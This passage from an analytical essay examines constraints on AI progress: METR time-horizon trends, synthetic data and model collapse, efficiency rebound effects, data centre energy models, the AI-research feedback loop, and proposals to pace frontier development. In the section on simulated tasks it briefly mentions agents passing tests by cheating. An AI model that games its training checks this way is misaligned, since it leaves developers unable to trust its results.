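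METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has the most useful figures on what followed. Its "time horizon" is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong from early 2026, calculated from METR's data that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving fast and were becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains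 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that METR's update included much longer tasks, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. These findings are consistent with somewhat slower growth, but not with a stall.

The limit on training text was real, but it didn't stall AI, because developers changed what they scaled. AI's continued progress therefore doesn't show that text is plentiful.

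The gains are also uneven in a way that fits this explanation. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because no program can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded.

### Where synthetic data gets its information

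Synthetic data is training data that models or programs produce, and it is easy to make in large quantities. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were already generating about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. However, a model learns little from training on its own unselected output, because that output contains only what the model could already produce. The useful methods therefore all add information from outside the model.

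Rephrasing is the most conservative of these methods. A model rewrites existing text, perhaps turning a rambling forum thread into questions and answers. The new version contains no facts beyond those in the source and in the rewriting model, but a fact is easier to learn from several phrasings, and messy pages become usable. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested this by training more than 1,000 models on different mixtures. With large data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. Using a rewriting model larger than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably produce better data, which suggests that the next limit is the supply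 of source text worth rewriting. Varying the text without changing its wording seems to add less. Chai and Xiong split the same text into different tokens on each pass, which helped only when the text was repeated many times.

In distillation, a smaller or weaker model learns from the output of a stronger one. The student can gain a great deal from what the teacher extracted from its own data and compute. Because the teacher doesn't improve, distillation spreads ability more readily than it extends it, and the next limit is the quality of the best available teacher. A lab can raise that limit by letting its best model think for longer and training a successor on the results, but this takes more compute.

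A model can surpass the sources it learnt from by training on problems with checkable answers. It attempts a mathematical or programming problem many times, a program tests each attempt, and training favours those that pass. Each test result adds at most one bit of new information, but that information comes from the rules of arithmetic or the behaviour of real software rather than from the model's assessment of its own work. Villalobos and colleagues cite AlphaGeometry, which learnt to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data.

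This method needs problems of the right difficulty. A model that succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts will produce about five correct solutions in 100 attempts, but one that succeeds once in 10,000 will usually produce none and so have nothing to learn from. The method also takes a lot of compute. At a 5 per cent success rate, the model generates 20 tokens for every token of a correct solution. Generating them takes 40 FLOP per parameter, at two FLOP each, and training on the correct token takes six more. The total is nearly eight times the compute needed to train on a token of ordinary text.

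There is some doubt about how much such training adds. Epoch AI cites early evidence from Yue and colleagues (2025), who compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the originals caught up or overtook them when both had many attempts. On this evidence, the training made models more reliable at tasks they could already sometimes do, whereas distillation gave them new abilities. Many rounds of training may achieve more than this suggests, because a model that learns to reliably solve problems it once solved only rarely can then start to solve harder ones. AlphaZero went from random play to superhuman chess by playing against itself, though the rules of chess determine the result of every game unambiguously.

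Practice in simulated tasks extends the idea from single answers to long sequences of actions. An agent might repair a program inside a copy of a real software project, reading error messages and trying again. It learns from the consequences of its actions as well as from the final result, and much of this information never appears in public text. But someone has to build each environment and write a test that the agent can't pass by cheating. Longer tasks also use more compute for each final result. Epoch AI expects hard problems with easily verified solutions to become more valuable for this reason. Where no program can check the result, another model can judge it, but then the judge's errors become part of the training.

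All four methods turn compute into data to some degree. They therefore put more pressure on the supply of chips and power.

### Model collapse

Training on generated data can also cause model collapse, a serious loss of quality and variety that occurs when models are trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. We can show the mechanism with a bell curve by drawing n samples from it, fitting a new curve to them, drawing n new samples from the fit, and repeating. Each fitted curve is centred on the average of its own samples rather than the true average, so it tends to slightly underestimate the spread of the curve that produced them. Its expected variance, a measure of spread, is (1 − 1/n) times that of the previous curve.

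With n = 100, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the original, or about 37 per cent. A few runs with unusually high variance raise that average, and the typical run keeps only about 13 per cent. The centre of the curve also shifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

With n = 10,000, by contrast, 100 rounds remove only about 1 per cent of the expected variance. Collapse is slow when datasets are large and rounds are few, but rare facts have small samples even in a dataset of trillions of tokens. If a fact appears once on average in each generated dataset, there is a 37 per cent chance that it is missing from the next one, and a model that learns only from that dataset can't recover it.

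Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found the same pattern in real models. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated this for several generations. Errors accumulated, and later models produced repetitive and sometimes absurd text. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept a random tenth of the original articles in each round.

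Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that replacing all the data each round is an unrealistic assumption, because people keep their old data. In a simple statistical model, they showed that replacement makes the error caused by noise grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so after 100 rounds it is 100 times the starting level. If each new batch is instead added to the real data and all the earlier batches, the error added each round shrinks as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the starting level. Experiments with language models and with models of images and molecules gave similar results. This is a strong reply to the claim that collapse is inevitable, but a bounded error only means that the synthetic data does limited harm, not that it helps.

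### Does the fix fail?

In the "fixes that fail" archetype, a quick remedy relieves a problem while its side effects make the same problem worse later. Bhardwaj and colleagues apply it to synthetic data, which relieves the shortage for a while but leaves high-quality human text as scarce as before. In their diagram, synthetic data then increases misinformation, causes model collapse and makes authentic text harder to identify, so the quality of training data declines.

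The part about collapse assumes the conditions of Shumailov's experiment, in which each generation of models learns mainly from the output of the last. Bhardwaj and colleagues themselves call it vital to preserve human data and to be able to distinguish it from synthetic data. A developer who does both removes much of the side effect. Kang and colleagues' results are also mixed. They saw no sign of collapse from a single round of training on rephrased text, but mixtures containing textbooks that a model had written from scratch showed some of the expected harm.

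Synthetic data is likely to fail as a fix when it replaces human data, when nothing outside the model checks it, and when the process runs for many rounds. The damage is greatest for rare knowledge. Synthetic data relieves the limiting factor when human data stays in the mixture and each round adds a verdict on the output, a better teacher or feedback from a working environment. Mathematics and programming meet these conditions, and the continued gains METR found would be hard to explain if the fix had failed there. For work that needs judgement, the question is unresolved, and Bhardwaj and colleagues' warning carries more weight.

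It matters most for the public web, which no single developer controls. In 2024 Wordfreq, a project that tracked how often people use words, stopped updating because "generative AI has polluted the data", according to its closing notice. This resembles overshoot and collapse, since wider use of AI erodes the supply of text that AI depends on. Developers can keep copies of the web from before 2022, but those copies contain nothing about later events. To use newer text, they have to separate human writing from AI output, and the labels and watermarks that Bhardwaj and colleagues reviewed were not reliable enough for that.

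## Efficiency gains: how far they raise the limit

Synthetic data adds to the demand for chips and power, and efficiency gains can reduce that demand. Efficiency covers three things that improve at very different rates: how much calculation can be done with a unit of energy, how much useful output a running model produces from that calculation, and how little compute it takes to train a model to a given ability.

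### Three rates

Computation per unit of energy improves slowest. According to Epoch AI, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while their power needs doubled each year. That implies about 25% more computation per watt each year. OpenAI tripled its data centre power in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, which implies about 33% more computation per watt each year.

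Individual sites can lag well behind. Epoch AI lists an Anthropic and Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, with the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips and 1.1 GW of power capacity. That is roughly 1,570 watts per H100-equivalent, only slightly less than the 1,700 watts per chip in Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B.

Useful output per calculation depends partly on how quickly a chip can move data. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as calculations per second. By this index, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

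The index compares hardware, so it misses the gains from small models that match older, larger ones. Prices reflect those gains. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had fallen about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares this to a $50,000 car selling for $296 two years later. But prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers, so the rate of price decline is not a rate of energy saving.

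*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates of how fast training is becoming more efficient. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Estimates for newer models range from threefold a year for pre-training to tenfold a year for the whole training process. The range is wide partly because good figures for training compute are scarce after 2024.

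This third gain multiplies physical compute, and researchers call the product effective compute. If a lab's physical compute grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with world supply, and its algorithms improve threefold, its effective compute grows 7.5-fold.

### What efficiency does to the power sum

Of the three gains, only the first reduces the power needed for a training run with a fixed number of FLOP. In Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, a 2030 training run still needs about 200 times (5,000/24) as much power as Llama 3.1 405B's did.

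The 5,000-fold increase in compute is about 12.3 doublings. More efficient chips and less precise arithmetic provide three of them, and training for three times as long provides another 1.6. New power supply has to provide the remaining 7.7. Longer training saves no energy, because it spreads the same consumption over more days. The run would use 625 times as much energy as Llama's (5,000/8).

Later measurements of efficiency gains are close to the forecast's assumption. The forecast was based on chips becoming four times as efficient in six years, or improving by a factor of 1.26 a year, and the rates above are 1.25 and 1.33. If those two rates continue to 2030, the training run would need 4 to 6 GW, compared with 6 GW in the original forecast.

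The growth rate matters far more. Epoch AI now estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the forecast assumed fourfold. Six years of fivefold growth from Llama's level would be a 15,600-fold increase, and the run would need about 18 GW. Chip supply probably rules that out. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 12 times Llama's compute but only 1/400 of the forecast's figure for 2030.

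### When savings raise consumption

Efficiency also makes AI cheaper, and cheaper AI attracts more use. Suppose efficiency rises by a factor e, so that each token needs 1/e as much of some resource, and suppose the price falls in the same proportion. Economists measure how strongly demand responds with the price elasticity, ε. If demand is proportional to price^(−ε), it rises by a factor of e^ε. Resource use is demand multiplied by the resource needed per token, so it changes by

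e^ε × (1/e) = e^(ε − 1)

When efficiency doubles and ε is 0.5, resource use falls by 29 per cent. It would fall by 50 per cent if demand stayed the same, so the rebound effect cancels about two fifths of the saving. When ε is 1.5, resource use rises by 41 per cent. This increase is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025) applies the argument to AI and concludes that efficiency alone does not ensure lower consumption.

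Total spending on AI, which is the industry's revenue, is price multiplied by demand. In this model it changes by the same factor as resource use, e^(ε − 1). A 41 per cent rise in both would give a company that wants more AI a bigger market and more money for its next data centre, but it would also mean that a policy of using efficiency to reduce AI's energy use had failed.

The assumption that the price falls in proportion is doubtful. The New Carlisle data centre cost about $35 billion, or $7 billion a year if its owners write it off over five years. Electricity for a constant 1.1 GW load would cost about $0.6 billion a year at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour. That is about 8 per cent of the combined cost, so halving it lowers the total by only 4 per cent. Even if ε is 1.5, demand would rise by about 6 per cent and energy use would fall by 47 per cent. Larger rebounds should come from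 the other two gains, because they reduce the number of chips a task needs and so cut nearly the whole cost.

In a power shortage, however, a company that can't get a larger grid connection and halves its energy per calculation will probably do twice as many calculations on the connection it has. Its energy use stays at the limit, and in the archetype's terms, K has doubled. But at 1.3-fold a year, efficiency takes about 2.6 years to double, and a lab whose compute grows fourfold a year uses up that doubling in six months.

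The elasticity of demand for AI (ε) is hard to estimate. Token use has grown about tenfold a year while the price of a given ability has fallen 13-fold, which would put ε at about 0.9 if price were the only cause. But better models also attract users, which biases this estimate upward. Many users also spend the savings on stronger models, so the price they pay per token has fallen less than 13-fold, which biases the estimate downward.

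Bhardwaj and colleagues diagram the same conflict. In a balancing loop, efficiency gains reduce the use of energy and water. In a reinforcing loop, they encourage more hardware and larger models. The diagram can't show which loop is stronger, and the researchers acknowledge that the strength of the rebound "needs to be established". In the simple formula, the stronger loop depends on whether ε is above or below 1.

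### Two models of data centre energy

Forecasts of computing's electricity use have proved far too high before, which is a reason not to assume the worst. *Feeding the Machine* (Özgün, McConnell and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Norwegian risk-management company DNV, reviews some examples. In 1999 a Forbes article predicted that computers and the internet would use nearly half of America's electricity within a decade, but they used a few per cent. In 2015 researchers expected data centre consumption to triple in ten years, yet it stayed at 1 to 2 per cent of world supply through the 2010s. The forecasters had extrapolated past growth and underestimated how much operators would do to cut their electricity bills by running several virtual servers on one machine, improving cooling, and moving work into very large, efficient sites.

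DNV's system dynamics model runs from 1980 to 2060 and has five reinforcing loops and four balancing ones. In one balancing loop, operators buy more efficient chips when energy makes up a larger share of the price they charge. The model also applies a version of Liebig's rule, in which the share of planned data centres that companies can build depends on whichever is scarcer, power or chips. In the paper's main run, for North America, energy demand more than quadruples between 2025 and 2060 despite large efficiency gains.

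The modellers' tests of that result are more informative than the result itself. When they doubled or halved energy efficiency, AI's energy demand changed in roughly inverse proportion. There was therefore little rebound, which fits electricity's small share of the cost. When they halved the computing performance of new chips, energy demand fell drastically, presumably because computing became too expensive for many uses.

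The main run looks low as a forecast. Its consumption quadruples in 35 years, or about 4 per cent a year, while the IEA expects data centres worldwide to roughly double their consumption by 2030. The main run also never reaches a grid limit, though developers were already waiting years for connections in 2026. In the model, cutting grid availability to a half or a quarter reduced AI's capacity in proportion and did not affect general computing.

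John Sterman, a system dynamicist at MIT, and Jennifer Turliuk study AI's effect on the climate rather than on the grid. Their work began as Turliuk's MIT thesis, which Sterman advised. In that thesis, *The Net Climate Impact of AI*, Turliuk (2025) proposed a score that weighs AI's immediate emissions against its possible later savings. In *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Sterman and Turliuk (2026) distinguish two rebound effects. In the direct one, cheaper AI leads to more use of AI. In the indirect one, AI makes the economy more productive, and a richer economy uses more energy of every kind. They also warn of a "carbon debt", because AI's emissions come before any savings and the warming they cause in the meantime persists.

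According to Climate Interactive, which develops the climate simulator En-ROADS with MIT, the simulator's baseline has data centres using about 810 terawatt-hours in 2026 and nearly 6,500 in 2100. Walsh, in *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?*, reports that in En-ROADS, AI and data centres add about a tenth of a degree of warming by 2100, and faster efficiency gains make a negligible difference. This is weaker evidence of a direct rebound than it may seem, because even eliminating all those emissions would avoid only a tenth of a degree.

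The indirect rebound is larger. If AI eventually raises world output by 25 per cent, simulated warming by 2100 rises from 3.3 to 3.6 °C. But Climate Interactive considers this boost too uncertain to include in its baseline, and any other cause of faster growth would also raise energy demand. Sterman and Turliuk recommend carbon pricing, among other policies. A carbon price limits both rebounds because it makes fossil energy more expensive, however efficiently people use it.

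### AI research as a second growth loop

AI now does some of the research that improves training algorithms. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help find still better algorithms. This is a second reinforcing loop, alongside the one that runs through revenue, and in principle it can continue without new chips.

Cunningham and colleagues work out when it could sustain itself. They multiply three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent:

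loop strength = (return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency)

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even with staff and compute held fixed. If it is below 1, the loop amplifies the effect of outside inputs but fades without them.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and on that scale the third term is about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more point on the index makes research at least 15 per cent (1/6.5) more productive.

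Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that fourfold gain compounds at 9 per cent a point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.6. Even at that strength, an initial gain leads to a second gain 0.6 times as large, then a third 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of about two and a half times the initial gain.

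The conclusion that the loop is below 1 is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker. But if algorithms now improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate they cite, while research effort still triples, the return to research is ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1. The threshold then drops to 7 per cent, which the loop has already passed. Research effort is probably growing faster too, which raises the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, and Epoch AI found in October that its researchers' use of these agents was doubling roughly every month. The published figures don't show which side of 1 the loop is now on, but they suggest that it is getting stronger.

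Much of the dispute is about compute for experiments. In 2024, OpenAI spent only 10 per cent of its research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments and other development, according to one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If careful thought can partly replace experiments, extra AI researchers help even when compute is fixed. For example, if research output is proportional to the square root of the product of researchers and compute, ten times the researchers produce 3.2 times the output. But if every idea needs its own test, extra researchers add nothing once all the chips are in use. AI researchers also run on chips that could run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) used changes in the relative price of labour and compute to estimate how far labour can replace compute, but their results were inconclusive.

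The best evidence for a compute limit comes from *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), which found that pre-training algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale, so many advances help only in big runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further adds nothing until the lab gets more compute. In that case, the second loop would have the same limiting factor as the first.

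They reply that labs may have found algorithms suited to large runs because those labs were planning large runs. If compute stopped growing, labs would have a reason to look for other kinds. This is plausible but hard to test with historical data, because compute grew every year.

The loop could also stall because AI helps with some parts of the work more than others. If two processes each take half the compute, cutting one's compute to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so progress may come in spurts that end when the harder parts become the limit.

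### Choosing a limit in advance

The other lesson from the archetype is to choose a limit before reaching one, as Kim's printer company does when it holds back marketing. Two proposals apply this to AI, but they limit different things.

Bhardwaj and colleagues want to limit resource use. In the moderate version of their "frugal AI", developers aim for resource efficiency instead of ever better performance. In the more radical version, they replace efficiency with sufficiency and ask "what's good enough?" The paper's own rebound diagram is an objection to the moderate version, since a cheaper model may attract enough extra use to cancel the saving. Sufficiency avoids this by limiting demand, but someone has to decide what is enough. A model good enough for drafting letters may not be good enough for finding drugs, and the value of a better one is hard to know before anyone has built it. A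 company that stops at "good enough" also risks losing customers to one that doesn't, so the limit would probably need a tax or a rule that applies to every company.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to limit the speed of AI development but opposes a general pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

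The waiting period acts directly on the research loop. Suppose each generation of models takes six months and multiplies effective compute by four, for 16-fold growth a year. Adding a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to nine months and cuts growth to about 6.3-fold. If AI researchers shortened the cycle to one month, the wait would lengthen it to four, leaving three generations a year instead of twelve. The wait therefore slows the loop most when it is fastest, but does little about energy use. Frugal AI might even speed up the loop, because learning to do more with less compute drives it.

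David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that established companies would write rules that protect them from competitors. Small labs would find it harder to afford testing and waiting, though rules that covered only the strongest models would spare most of them. American law would also not bind developers abroad, and regulators would need to define "much stronger" at a time when METR finds the relevant abilities harder to measure.

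People who consider the strongest models too dangerous to build have the opposite complaint, that a fixed wait doesn't ensure the problems evaluators find will be solved. Kim's comparison of lead times with doubling times also applies to evaluators. As models take on longer tasks, thorough tests take longer to run, and 90 days may no longer be enough.
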